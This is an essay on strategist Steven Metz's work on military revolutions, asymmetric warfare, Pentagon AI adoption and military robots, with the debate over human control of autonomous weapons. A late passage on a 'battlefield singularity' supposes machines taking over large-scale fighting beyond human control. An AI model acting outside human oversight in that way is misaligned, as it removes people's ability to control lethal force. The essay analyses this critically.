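# Steven Metz on AI, robotics and the future of armed conflict

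## Metz's career and his theory of military revolutions

Steven Metz is an American strategist who has written since 1994 about how information technology, robots and autonomous machines change war, and why they may not give the United States the advantage it expects. Much of this work grew out of a debate over the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), a sudden, large rise in military effectiveness that comes from combining new technology with new methods and organizations. The debate took place in the 1990s, well before modern artificial intelligence, and Metz's contributions to it were about armies and states at least as much as machines.

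Metz studied philosophy and international studies at the University of South Carolina and earned a doctorate in political science at Johns Hopkins. In 1993 he joined the Strategic Studies Institute, a research body within the US Army War College. He stayed there until 2020, then served as a professor of national security and strategy at the college until 2024. From 2012 to 2019 he also wrote a weekly defense column for World Politics Review. He is now an adjunct fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. He has more than four hundred publications, on subjects from insurgency to future war.

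### Where the idea of an RMA came from

The revolution in military affairs (RMA) began as a Soviet idea. In the late 1970s Soviet officers watched the United States, which had better technology, fit advanced sensors and guided weapons into new military systems, and tried to work out what an enemy could do with them. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that would join surveillance, command and long-range conventional weapons closely enough to strike targets throughout a country almost at once. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had followed the Soviet writings on this for years, and in 1991 he asked his military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to judge whether the theorists were right.

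The resulting assessment circulated in July 1992 and reached the public ten years later. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Krepinevich (2002) agreed that a period of major change had begun but insisted that technology alone could not bring it about. Armed forces had to build the technology into working systems, find new ways to operate and reorganize themselves around both. Analysts later replaced the term "military-technical revolution" with RMA, largely because some readers equated the revolution with its technology.

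By then the Gulf War of 1991 had provided a prominent example of the idea. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that precision weapons disabled Iraqi command and control, satellite navigation let American armor cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard, and ground combat ended after about 100 hours. Krepinevich was more cautious, because American forces had needed nearly six months to tie their systems together and even then realized only a fraction of the combat potential. He guessed that the revolution was roughly where mechanized warfare had been in the early 1920s.

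Metz entered the argument with James Kievit, an Army engineer officer who had worked as a force structure analyst. The two had already published a monograph in 1994 on the RMA and conflict short of war. In *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, Metz and Kievit (1995) reviewed the hopes of American advocates. US strategy required being able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time while the available forces shrank, so planners badly wanted more effect for less money. Advocates expected precise and nonlethal weapons to make force acceptable again to a public that would not tolerate many casualties. Some thought a peacekeeping force with such weapons might have stopped the Bosnian conflict from becoming outright war. They also hoped that a lengthening American lead would convince other states that catching up cost too much. Metz and Kievit thought that this literature described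 the RMA well enough but contained very little theory, and that most of its writers assumed the rest of the world would stay the same.

### Major and minor revolutions

Metz and Kievit offered a set of hypotheses, starting from a disagreement over how many military revolutions there had been. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler recognized only two in history, one agricultural and one industrial, while Krepinevich had found ten since the fourteenth century. Metz and Kievit held that both counts were right, because small revolutions happen inside large ones.

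A minor revolution, in their account, tends to start from a single technological or social change, takes less than a decade and mainly affects the battlefield. Examples include Napoleon's division of his army into corps and the adoption of rifled weapons. A major revolution combines economic, social, cultural and military changes, usually takes longer than a decade and directly affects strategy. States have more choice in a minor revolution. Leaders who understand it can steer it, and some states can do without it, as various countries did without panzer armies or amphibious forces and suffered no serious harm. Nobody could steer the industrialization of war, and every state that wanted to remain a serious power had to build some form of mass army supported by factories.

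They also warned that an army can gain combat power while becoming less useful to its government. Victorian British riflemen had a decisive advantage over poorly armed tribesmen, but they were worse off than before against Europeans with the same rifles, because their superior drill mattered less at long range. In the American Civil War, the rifle made infantry deadlier and battles less decisive.

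As for their own time, they thought that a minor revolution based on the silicon chip was under way and that robotics and "psychotechnology", their word for technology that manipulates perceptions, beliefs and attitudes, would drive the next. A major revolution might also be starting, out of the interaction of all these with biotechnology and social change. They shared with many other analysts the expectation that the current RMA would come in two stages:

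| Purpose | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting casualties | Long-range strikes, stealth, precision, information dominance, missile defense | Robotics, nonlethal weapons, psychotechnology, elaborate cyberdefense |
| Coordination | Better communications, computers, satellite positioning, "smart" weapons | Swarms of tiny intelligence-gathering machines, "brilliant" weapons |
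| Organization | Joint task forces, ad hoc coalitions | A single service or none, highly flexible units, millions of small weapons converging on a target |

The outline was older than the monograph. Krepinevich reported that Soviet writers had already put robotics, lasers and particle beams into a second stage. The closest idea to present-day military AI in the 1995 theory is the "brilliant" weapon, which could make sophisticated decisions about when and how to act. This was a forecast of what weapons would do, without an explanation of how they would do it.

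### The cycle, and the case of blitzkrieg

Metz and Kievit also proposed that revolutions run in a cycle: stasis, initiation, critical mass, response, culmination and consolidation, then stasis again. (They put consolidation before response in one sentence, but after it in their hypotheses and examples.) Their most frequent example is the German blitzkrieg, the fast combined attack by tanks and aircraft that overran France in 1940, and it illustrates nearly every phase.

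States seldom start a military revolution unless they have lost a war or fear that they are falling behind, because radical change is frightening and its outcome is unpredictable. By Metz and Kievit's account, the Germans saw after their defeat in 1918 that they were unlikely to reach their political aims without another war, and that they could not win one with the forces they had. Engines, aircraft and radio were improving everywhere, and the best writing on armored warfare came from Britons and Frenchmen such as J.F.C. Fuller, B.H. Liddell Hart and Charles de Gaulle. The German army differed in giving its visionaries the authority to rebuild doctrine, tactics and training, while the British and French armies merely tolerated theirs.

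A military revolution reaches critical mass when concepts, organizations and technology come together. This takes time because reformers start without a clear plan and try many approaches that fail. In the meantime they need protection, which usually comes from ignorance or division among their enemies. France, for example, spent the years between the world wars perfecting the set-piece battle.

The breakthrough state has its greatest advantage just after critical mass, before other states have found a response, so it is tempted to strike early. Metz and Kievit interpret Germany's attacks on France and the Soviet Union as examples of this. Some in the German military had argued for waiting, but Hitler believed that Germany's lead could only shrink, as it later did. Other states can respond asymmetrically, by looking for a countermeasure, or symmetrically, by copying the breakthrough. The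 Soviet Union copied German methods after its near-defeat in 1941 and 1942 and eventually used them to beat Germany. Krepinevich dates Germany's dominance in land warfare from 1939 to 1942, which means it lasted about three years after two decades of preparation.

A revolution culminates when further change no longer seems worth the cost or risk. In the consolidation that follows, rival armies resemble one another, and only better training and leadership give one an advantage. Frederick the Great won his battles in such a period, when nearly every European army had already adopted muskets and bayonets. Economic and political strength matter more than military innovation during consolidation, which helps explain why so many innovators eventually lost. Metz and Kievit cite Genghis Khan, Napoleon, Imperial Germany and Nazi Germany as examples. They conclude that a state with a breakthrough but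 a poor strategy will usually lose to one that understands the breakthrough later but has a better strategy. They expected the cycle to speed up in the twenty-first century until military affairs were in something like permanent revolution.

### Whether the United States should pursue it

The monograph dealt with policy as well as theory. It argued that Americans tended to skip the question of whether to pursue the RMA at all, and attributed this to a national habit of regarding technical progress as both good and inevitable.

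Metz and Kievit's first argument against vigorously pursuing a military revolution was that precise long-range strikes work best on a middling opponent with rigid central command and plenty of tanks, guns and aircraft to target. Such strikes do much less against guerrillas or terrorists, and perhaps against an equal, a weakness they called the band-width problem. An American drive for new capabilities would also push other states to look for countermeasures and might set off an arms race. Military superiority could tempt Washington to neglect economic and political power, as it had tempted Napoleon and Hitler. Allies might also come to fear a United States that no longer needed them. For this argument, Metz and Kievit drew on Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century social theorist, who speculated that people first divided their labor to keep the peace, since a man is less likely to attack someone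 whose skills he needs.

However, the RMA could bring real gains against at least some regional aggressors. Lower casualties would make force easier to use, which could strengthen deterrence, because enemies from Ho Chi Minh to Saddam Hussein had counted on domestic politics to restrain American power. A country that waited for a rival to move first might also fall behind, since new attitudes, doctrine and training take far longer to develop than new equipment.

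Metz and Kievit judged the reasons in favor more pressing, but several items appear on both the list for and the list against. Force that is easier to use deters aggressors but also invites overuse, and a military designed to fight opponents like Iraq is an asset only if it faces such opponents. Facts about the technology cannot settle these questions, so they concluded that strategy must be the "lodestar". Planners, they argued, should decide what the country wants its forces to be able to do before asking what technology allows. If the aim was to spread democracy, the United States would need soldiers who could occupy a country for years, with nonlethal weapons and good armor. If it meant to withdraw from foreign conflicts, it would need defenses and the means for short punitive strikes. Against terrorists and criminal gangs, scientists and high-tech police might matter more than soldiers.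 In 1995 they thought it was too early for a complete transformation, and they wanted the armed forces to protect their unconventional thinkers until the time came. They also wanted civilians in the debate, because it was partly about what the United States ought to do with its power.

### How well the theory holds up

Metz and Kievit presented their hypotheses as raw material for others to test, and the hypotheses need testing. Their examples run from the Assyrians to the Gulf War, but nearly all are innovations that worked, at least for a time. They did not count the states that feared defeat and empowered visionaries without achieving a revolution, so they could not show that these conditions produce revolutions.

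The line between major and minor revolutions is also hard to draw. Metz and Kievit list panzer armies among the minor ones, which are supposed to take less than a decade, yet they date the development of blitzkrieg from 1918 to 1940. They say that circumstances allowed some nations to do without panzer armies at no inordinate risk, but this was evidently not true of France. The Gulf War suggested a new revolution, but they allow that the American victory may instead have been a triumph of training in the last phase of the blitzkrieg revolution. If they could not tell after the war which it was, a defense planner in the middle of events is unlikely to do better.

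In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), the British-American strategist Colin Gray made a similar complaint about the whole RMA literature. He pointed out that its argument risks being circular. Analysts define an RMA by a dramatic increase in effectiveness, so they can be sure one has occurred only after it has won a battle, and the victory may have had other causes. Germany's success in 1940, the standard example, owed much to the extraordinary incompetence of the French high command.

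Part of a fair reply comes from Gray himself, who kept the concept, with reservations, because the pace of military change does sometimes jump. He also saw some value in a distinction that the historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox drew in 2001 between RMAs, which states pursue on purpose, and uncontrollable "military revolutions" such as the French and the Industrial. Metz and Kievit had proposed a very similar distinction six years earlier. They can also answer the point about France, since they treat effectiveness as relative and expect a breakthrough to depend on the enemy's blindness. But once the enemy's mistakes are part of the theory, it becomes very difficult to say how much the new way of fighting contributed.

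The war in Ukraine has reopened the argument. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Stephen Biddle of Columbia University described the changes as evolutionary. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting stock in 1943 alone. Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Those figures predate the mass use of attack drones. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, reports that drone units now make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. He bases his case for a new RMA mainly on changes in concepts and organization, where Metz and Kievit would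 have looked, and he concedes that contemporaries rarely recognize such shifts.

Wirtz takes a third view, that drones are the next phase of the revolution the Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. That would fit the second stage in Metz and Kievit's forecast, in which robotics follows precision and information. The fit was still only partial in April 2026, because the "brilliant" weapon described in 1995 had yet to take over the fighting. According to Zagorodnyuk, fully autonomous weapons were still immature then, and human operators supplied much of the intelligence behind the drones.

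## How adversaries adapt and whether US defense institutions keep up

Metz expects most technological leads to be temporary. A lead gives rivals a reason to look for countermeasures, and a force that perfects one way of fighting tends to neglect the others. In his writing from 1995 to 2001, he develops both points and asks whether the Pentagon can adapt faster than its enemies.

### The band-width problem

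Metz and Kievit illustrated the band-width problem, the weakness of a force built for one kind of enemy, with historical cases. For most of the Middle Ages, the only serious threat to a well-armored knight was another knight. By the fifteenth century, archers at Agincourt and pikemen elsewhere were destroying knights. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration relied on the threat of nuclear strikes, a policy called massive retaliation, to avoid the expense of large conventional forces. By the end of the decade, the US military was poorly equipped for guerrilla wars and regional expeditions.

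In 1995 Metz and Kievit feared that the Army would repeat an earlier mistake, because its modernization program, Force XXI, still assumed enemies with large tank forces. Insurgents are harder to target than such forces because they disperse and emit few electronic signals. They often organize in cells, so killing a leader may not paralyze them. They also live among civilians, which makes strikes less effective and harder to justify. Terrorists need only a few successes, while the public expects counterterrorism to be nearly flawless.

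Metz and Kievit thought a war against an equal opponent could become a bloody stalemate like the First World War. The United States could not safely ship an army within the enemy's reach, and both sides might have weapons so accurate that any electronic emission would draw an attack. "To turn on equipment would be to die," they wrote. They expected critics to reply that older kinds of forces also do badly against guerrillas, and answered that the money and effort spent on a precision-strike force would not be available for anything else.

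The Iraq war of 2003 appears to support Metz and Kievit's argument only in part. American-led forces quickly beat a centralized army of the kind that Metz and Kievit had called the perfect opponent, then struggled for years against insurgents. But Milevski (2014), in *Asymmetry Is Strategy, Strategy Is Asymmetry*, points out that the insurgency took a few months to become serious, and that the United States wasted that time by failing to put the country in order. Some of the trouble therefore came from bad governing, which a differently designed army would not have fixed.

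### How rivals catch up

Before the modern age, rivals could take decades or even centuries to answer a military breakthrough because they had to understand it and then change their own organization and training. Metz and Kievit expected global communication to shorten both steps. In *The Next Twist of the RMA* (2000), Metz added that computer-assisted design and artificial intelligence make it easier to reverse-engineer technology, which erodes a military lead. This is the article's only direct mention of AI.

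Metz thought many poorer states would become advanced in a few chosen areas, especially in fooling or destroying American sensors, though he did not expect them to match the United States in every area. A motto of the time was that if US forces could find a target, they could kill it. Metz thought the "if" might be the most important part, particularly if anyone could buy the means to camouflage a target or deceive a sensor.

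Metz borrowed a longer forecast of this contest from Martin Libicki, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Once both sides have guided weapons, Libicki argued, they will hide most of the time and appear only briefly to move or shoot. A side with better information technology can then build a "mesh" of sensors that finds anything worth hitting. Its enemies will eventually learn to attack the few large, expensive platforms that carry the mesh, so that side will need to replace them with millions of small, cheap devices. Metz noted that the United States was doing the opposite, buying ever more capable systems in ever smaller numbers. The mass use of cheap drones in Ukraine two decades later is closer to Libicki's forecast than to the American approach.

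### Asymmetry and its six forms

After talks between the Army and the Marine Corps in May 2000, the Army asked Metz's institute to define asymmetry for use in military doctrine. Most Pentagon definitions described only what an enemy might do to the United States, and a 1998 report from the National Defense University had equated asymmetry with not fighting fair. In *Asymmetry and U.S. Military Strategy*, Metz and Johnson (2001) wanted a definition that would apply to any country at any time. They defined strategic asymmetry as acting, organizing and thinking differently from an opponent to make the most of one's strengths, exploit the opponent's weaknesses, take the initiative or gain freedom of action.

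It is positive when a country uses a difference to its own advantage, as the United States does with superior training. It is negative when an opponent can use the difference against that country. Metz and Johnson listed at least six forms:

| Form | What differs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Tactics and operational concepts | Guerrillas against a regular army |
| Technology | Weapons and equipment | European armies in colonial wars |
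| Will | How much each side has at stake | Vietnam, Somalia |
| Norms | Ethical and legal standards | An enemy that uses human shields |
| Organization | How each side arranges its forces | Networks against hierarchies |
| Patience | How long each side will fight | An enemy that drags out a war |

These forms can reinforce one another. The United States prefers quick wars and keeps limited stocks of precision bombs and missiles, and replacing them means restarting dormant production lines. A patient enemy could prolong the fighting until those stocks ran low. American forces would then have to use less precise weapons and would kill more civilians, which would also give the enemy a moral advantage.

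Their main example for technology is the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that British colonial forces first used in the Matabele war of 1893–94, in what is now Zimbabwe. They quote Hilaire Belloc's line, "Whatever happens, we have got the Maxim gun and they have not." In one engagement, they report, 50 soldiers with four of the guns fought off 5,000 warriors. But according to OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, about 700 soldiers, paramilitaries and African auxiliaries used five Maxim guns to help repel more than 5,000 warriors in the war's opening battle. If both accounts describe the same fight, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by about seven to one rather than a hundred to one, though the guns would still have mattered a great deal.

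Metz and Johnson thought that a technological edge could be decisive when the weaker side had no time or ability to adapt, but that clever enemies tend to find counters in a long war. They called Vietnam the clearest example. They did not describe the counters used there, but their other remarks suggest some. The North Vietnamese had more at stake than the Americans, were prepared to fight for longer and won some sympathy as victims. A conventional army from the North, rather than the Viet Cong guerrillas, finally overthrew South Vietnam. By this account, the United States kept its technological lead in Vietnam, but the lead stopped deciding the outcome.

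Even so, Metz and Johnson expected the United States to keep its lead over certain enemies for a fairly long time, because it was willing to spend more on staying ahead than those enemies could spend on catching up.

### Whether asymmetry is just another word for strategy

Metz and Johnson's definition is open to the complaint that it covers almost any sensible plan. Stephen Blank, a colleague of Metz at the Strategic Studies Institute, made a similar complaint in *Rethinking Asymmetric Threats* (2003). He argued that because no two armies are alike, "asymmetry" can come to include virtually every difference between them. He also quoted the British strategist Lawrence Freedman, who had objected that asymmetry was becoming a synonym for any sound strategy against the United States, though Freedman was criticizing the Pentagon's 1999 definition, not Metz and Johnson's. Blank was willing to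 call enemies and their strategies asymmetric but wanted planners to classify threats by their effect. The September 11 attacks would then count as a strategic threat and the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole as a tactical one, although both were terrorist operations.

Milevski goes further and defines strategy itself as creating and exploiting asymmetry, which makes "asymmetric strategy" redundant. The Allies won the Second World War, the standard example of conventional war, by building huge advantages in industry, at sea and in the air. One German general compared fighting under Allied air supremacy to playing chess against someone who moves three pieces a turn.

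Metz and Johnson had already conceded part of this, writing that asymmetry is as old as warfare and that "not everything is asymmetry". But their definition rules out little, and it is inconsistent. It describes asymmetry as something people do to gain an advantage, yet it also allows asymmetry "by default". Their example is the American mountaineers who beat a Loyalist force at King's Mountain in 1780 by fighting in the only way they knew, which gave them an advantage they hadn't planned.

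The distinction between deliberate and accidental asymmetry is still useful, because an enemy who chose a method deliberately is more likely to change it when it stops working. The list of forms also holds up better against the criticism than the definition does. A planner can use it to ask how a particular enemy differs in will, patience or organization. It does not show which difference will matter, and Metz and Johnson admitted that nobody could know this beforehand.

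In *Asymmetric Warfare and the Future of the West*, Metz argued that asymmetric conflict had regained importance because major powers were unlikely to fight each other. On Milevski's view, asymmetric conflict would matter just as much if major powers did fight each other.

### A "conservative" revolution

By 2000 the Pentagon had accepted the idea of a military revolution, but Metz called its version "conservative". In official documents such as *Joint Vision 2020*, professional soldiers would still fight other states' armies with maneuver and firepower, only better, with the help of information technology. Metz saw the same habit in the Army's recovery from Vietnam. Defeat had made the Army open to new ideas, but the doctrine it produced, AirLand Battle, combined new technology with fast armored operations that General George Patton would have found familiar. Metz later described this as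 a general pattern in *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming* (2014), recalling that the first firearms strengthened formations of pikemen and the first tanks served as moving pillboxes for the infantry.

Metz considered the conservative approach necessary but doubted it would be enough, because a more radical phase might be starting. Wars would spread across the globe, so a single worldwide commander might replace the powerful regional ones. The outcome of a war might become clear within hours or even minutes. Before wars became that fast, he thought a large war between states might bring paralysis like that of 1915 to 1918, mainly because weapons of mass destruction would make it too dangerous to concentrate troops. The largely static front in Ukraine resembles this forecast, but the cause seems closer to the one he and Kievit gave in 1995, when they wrote of weapons that could hit whatever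 revealed itself.

In his monograph *Armed Conflict in the 21st Century* (2000), Metz widened the criticism. He argued that official thinking was too narrow because the information revolution would change politics, society and ethics as well as weapons. He predicted that enemies would organize as networks and that security would be privatized. The defense analyst Todor Tagarev lists some of Metz's proposals in his review *The Information Revolution and Post-Modern Warfare*. Metz divided future war into "formal", "informal" and "gray area" types, and suggested that gray area war might justify a national gendarmerie, a police force with military capabilities. Corporate armies and intelligence services might supplement a smaller peacetime military. He wondered whether the armed forces should organize by type of conflict instead of as an army, navy and air force, and whether they still needed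 to separate officers from enlisted personnel.

According to Tagarev, Metz thought that a successful military would need political leaders who could decide quickly, since fast transport cannot make up for time spent building consensus. Its commanders would need to be able and willing to plan constantly for change, rather than take the usual alternative of learning by losing a battle.

Keith Dickson, who taught at the Joint Forces Staff College, argued in *War in (Another) New Context* that even this was too cautious, because Metz's "post-modern" war was still essentially modern war with better connections. He believed a new era had begun in which fighters change identities easily and fight to control what people accept as true. One of his examples is the Iraqi soldiers who took off their uniforms in 2003. But soldiers have often hidden among civilians, and Metz and Johnson's categories of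 method and norms can describe this without assuming a new era.

### The remedies

Metz and Kievit had already identified career incentives as an obstacle. An armor officer can hardly argue for an army without tanks if he will soon return to a service built around them. They therefore proposed an autonomous organization to study the revolution, as RAND had studied nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Some of its officers would spend the rest of their careers there.

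Metz and Johnson offered five "strategic concepts" in 2001, and gave the most space to adaptability and to reducing vulnerability. To become more adaptable, the services would design equipment and units that they could quickly recombine, and practice forming new organizations for new kinds of enemies. Most military experiments and war games still featured a mechanized army that had invaded its neighbor. Metz and Johnson wanted more unusual opponents, and they wanted the red team, which plays the enemy, to be free to win. The Army had learned from losing to the red team at its National Training Center, but strategic war games seldom allowed such defeats. Congress and the Pentagon's leaders would have to accept that losing a game did not discredit a whole program. A new center for emerging threats would support this work, with close links to the services but enough independence to think creatively.

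Metz and Johnson argued that American forces would be less vulnerable if they did not depend on any one system. If the forces could not function without superior information, an attack on their information systems might be decisive, so troops should keep some older, low-tech skills. They compared this to knowing how to do arithmetic on paper even if one owns a computer. They also proposed temporary bases where only the landing strip was fixed, with decoys nearby to confuse enemy missiles.

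The remaining concepts were better intelligence on unconventional threats, drawing more on public sources; greater precision in both the physical and the psychological effects of force; and a homeland security strategy to close the gaps between agencies. The report, published eight months before September 11, also warned that planners were paying too little attention to protracted wars and networked enemies, which the United States soon faced in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its assurance that existing forces could handle most asymmetric threats or adapt quickly was less accurate.

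The Army has also suffered from too much imagination. An article in War on the Rocks describes its "Pentomic" reorganization of the 1950s, a radical redesign for the nuclear battlefield. The new battle groups were too small for prolonged combat, and the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions. This is a good argument for the experiments that Metz and Johnson wanted, and for using war games to expose a radical design's weaknesses before adopting it.

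### The Pentagon and AI

The Pentagon has recently moved quickly to adopt AI. In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (April 2026), Abou-Elias and Hartung criticized it for accelerating the use of AI in every area of its work. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, describes an official strategy that makes AI a central pillar of national power. Both congressional armed services committees wrote AI provisions into their versions of the 2026 defense bill. These direct the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI, develop rules for governing it and set up teams to oversee and assess the models.

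In 2000, Metz complained that the Pentagon put new technology into old ways of fighting, and buying AI quickly does not fix that. The teams and rules are at least organizational changes, but they affect how the Pentagon manages AI more than how it fights. Carol Kuntz's paper *Artificial Intelligence and War*, which the Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, comes closer to addressing his complaint. Kuntz warned that AI makes errors even in fields that have long used it. She recommended that the Pentagon develop better analytical tools, as well as operational concepts for using military AI and defending against it.

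Metz and Johnson were writing about digital information systems in general, but their advice about low-tech skills also applies to AI. A headquarters that relies on AI to find targets or plan operations will be in trouble if an enemy learns to deceive the model and the staff can no longer do the work themselves.

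## Military robots, human control and the decision to use force

In *The Next Twist of the RMA* (2000), Metz expected armies to use robots first for dangerous or tedious work, such as evacuating casualties under fire, clearing mines and operating where an enemy had used chemical or biological weapons. A later article in World Politics Review called these "helper" robots and described them as the least controversial kind. Metz thought the real decision would come when robots became able to fight. He expected that ability to take longest to develop on land, where the environment is much harder for a machine than in the air or at sea.

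Designers were then taking two approaches. The first was to develop machines, especially very small ones, whose sensors and propulsion were nothing like a person's. The Pentagon had a $35 million program for a bird-like scout with flapping wings, and an Army workshop in 1997 had imagined a "robotic tick" that would cling to an enemy tank, report on it and sabotage it at a set time. The second was to combine machines with living things. Researchers were already putting small mechanical parts into cockroaches, and Metz thought they might soon mount cameras on dogs, rats or birds and steer the animals with implants. The cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine loosely fit the first approach, though they are far larger than the machines that interested him most.

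Metz forecast that robots might make war more discriminating. He argued that governments still needed to use force but could no longer easily stir up the hatred that total war requires, so they wanted a way to punish an enemy's rulers without destroying the country. After the Gulf War, American commanders had boasted that they could choose which window a bomb went through, and Metz thought tiny robots might let them choose which person in the building to kill. "Killer robots the size of a grain of sand" might hunt down future dictators, and war might again become a sport for elites that did not involve most people.

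Metz saw that this would force Americans to rethink their objections to assassination. He knew of only three attempts to kill particular leaders during the Second World War, and a presidential directive prohibited such killings outside declared war. The forecast also assumes that a dead leader's successors would give in. Five years earlier, Metz and Kievit had been gloomier, warning that if a military revolution coincided with ethnic or religious hatred, an army could use the new technology to annihilate its enemies, including civilians.

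### Mixing robots and soldiers

By 2014 Metz was certain that a robot revolution on land would happen, though he did not claim to know how. His essay *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming* presents robots as a possible answer to two of the Army's problems: how to stay in a foreign country for years without spending too much or antagonizing the population, and how to survive against enemies with many sensors and precision weapons. On the second problem he quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, who argued that machines without crews can take more risks, so an army can buy cheaper ones in larger numbers.

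The use of aerial drones in Ukraine supports this, although it is only indirect evidence about ground robots. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. No country could lose crewed aircraft at that rate. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy responded by seeking a million more drones for 2024.

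Metz organized the essay around five questions, the first about the right mix of humans and robots. He thought that very dangerous missions, such as an assault on a defended position, might need no humans present. Counterinsurgency and peacekeeping would probably need many robots and few people. Robots could watch a large city for long periods, which would make it harder for insurgents to hide, and insurgents could no longer wear down American will by killing large numbers of soldiers. He and Kievit had argued in 1995 that precision strikes do little against guerrillas, and robots looked as if they might do better.

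Metz gave the example of a stabilization operation, in which outside troops try to restore order. The first force to enter would be mostly robots until it had suppressed armed opposition. Soldiers would then take over, because only people can build relationships and confidence among the population. Once they had done so, the force would again be mostly robots, or even only robots, which would keep watch for months or years and make the American presence less visible.

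Metz asked how a commander would know when to change the mix of soldiers and robots, but did not answer. The last change, when the soldiers leave, looks the most difficult. The population's confidence may depend on particular soldiers and disappear when they go, and insurgents who know the plan can wait until then. If violence returns, the commander must either send the soldiers back or give the robots more freedom to shoot. Metz also offered no evidence for the plan's assumption that people resent foreign robots less than foreign troops.

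Metz wrote that soldiers who deploy alongside robots would need the usual physical and mental qualities, but people who operate robots from a distance would not have to meet the same age and fitness standards, so the Army could recruit from a much larger pool. It might also create separate branches for operators and field soldiers, with different careers and rewards, though he expected difficulty in getting them to work as one team. The size of Ukraine's drone units suggests that these personnel questions now concern whole armies rather than a few specialists.

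### Human control and the comparison with mines

In 2000 Metz wrote that the idea of a system that kills without direct human control was frightening, and he expected bitter arguments over its rules of engagement. He asked whether programming a robot in advance would be enough or whether a person should approve each shot, but he did not answer the question.

By 2014 Metz had come closer to an answer. Many people insist on a human "in the loop", who must approve each use of force by a machine. Metz attributed their unease partly to stories in which robots turn on their creators, and argued that armies had not followed such a rule for a century. Mines, booby traps and improvised bombs kill as designed, without anyone approving each death. He added that some decisions may come too fast for a person to make, particularly when robots fight robots. "Like it or not", he wrote, part of the revolution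 would be designing algorithms that determine when a robot may use force on its own. The threshold might be high or low, depending on the mission, the surroundings, the enemy and political guidance. This was more a prediction than a recommendation, but it assumed that robots would have some autonomy to kill and left open only how much.

The mine disproves the claim that a person has always approved each killing, but it is a poor model for an autonomous weapon. 80,000 Hours, in an interview with Scharre, defined such a weapon as a complete platform that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A mine stays where a soldier put it and goes off when something presses on it, so the soldier knows where it can kill and what will trigger it, though not who the victim will be. A robot that moves through a town and classifies what it sees will make many choices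 that its commander cannot foresee individually. It may also make mistakes in conditions that its designers never tested.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. A mine resembles an autonomous munition at most, so the comparison with mines is little help in thinking about a robot vehicle that can attack several targets, and even less help in thinking about software that directs an entire operation.

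Unlike an ordinary mine, the robot could in principle hold its fire on recognizing a child or shut down when the war ended. But the comparison is awkward for Metz's argument because most states have joined a 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. According to World Politics Review's *Crossing the Rubicon*, activists modeled the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on the efforts to ban land mines and cluster munitions. The history of mines shows that killing without specific approval is old, but that does not mean governments should accept it.

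Metz's argument from speed is stronger, but it covers fewer cases. CNAS's *Meet the New Robot Army* (2018) counted more than 30 countries with defensive systems that work under human supervision. Such a system can shoot at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot, but an operator watches it and can turn it off, so people keep some control even at machine speed. A robot patrolling among civilians seldom needs that speed. It has no crew to protect, so it can wait for an operator's answer even if it might be hit in the meantime.

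Competition could weaken this distinction. If one army lets its machines fire without waiting for approval, its opponent will feel pressure to do the same. The interview with Scharre describes what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", a tipping point at which war moves too fast for humans to control and machines take over large-scale fighting. An operator with an off switch would then have little time to understand what the machines were doing.

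Metz expected the United States to face enemy robots, and not always to have the better ones, because most innovation in robotics came from private companies. He raised a possible compromise by asking whether American robots might have full autonomy to destroy other robots but not to attack people. That rule would fit the argument from speed quite closely. Metz noted one difficulty, that robots and humans may become hard to tell apart. A more ordinary problem is that the robot would have to detect whether anyone was inside a vehicle or standing next to it.

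### Rules and the campaign for a ban

*Crossing the Rubicon* dates from about 2016, when Metz was a World Politics Review columnist. His authorship is unconfirmed, so the article is not good evidence of his position. It contrasts the activists' views with those of Shawn Brimley and Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense in 2014. In a January 2014 report, the two had argued that robotic warfare was inevitable, largely because the private sector would drive it, and that the United States should master it before its enemies did.

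In 2000, Metz asked whether the spread of military robots could be controlled if private companies did most of the development. Private development does not rule out a treaty, since states have banned chemical weapons even though the chemical industry is private. Verification would be the greater problem, because a software change might allow a drone that waits for approval to fire without it.

Horowitz sorts the ethical debate into three issues: whether autonomous weapons can operate effectively, whether people can remain accountable for them, and whether leaving life-and-death decisions to machines undermines human dignity. Better engineering might settle the first. Metz's adjustable bar partly addresses the second, because a commander who set it recklessly could be held accountable for that choice. It is much less clear who should be accountable when a robot with a sensible setting kills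 the wrong person. The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made mistakes, because the objection is to letting a machine decide at all. Metz expected further ethical questions to emerge, but he does not address the question of dignity in his essay.

Supporters of a ban also fear an arms race. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, cited a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of one. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms.

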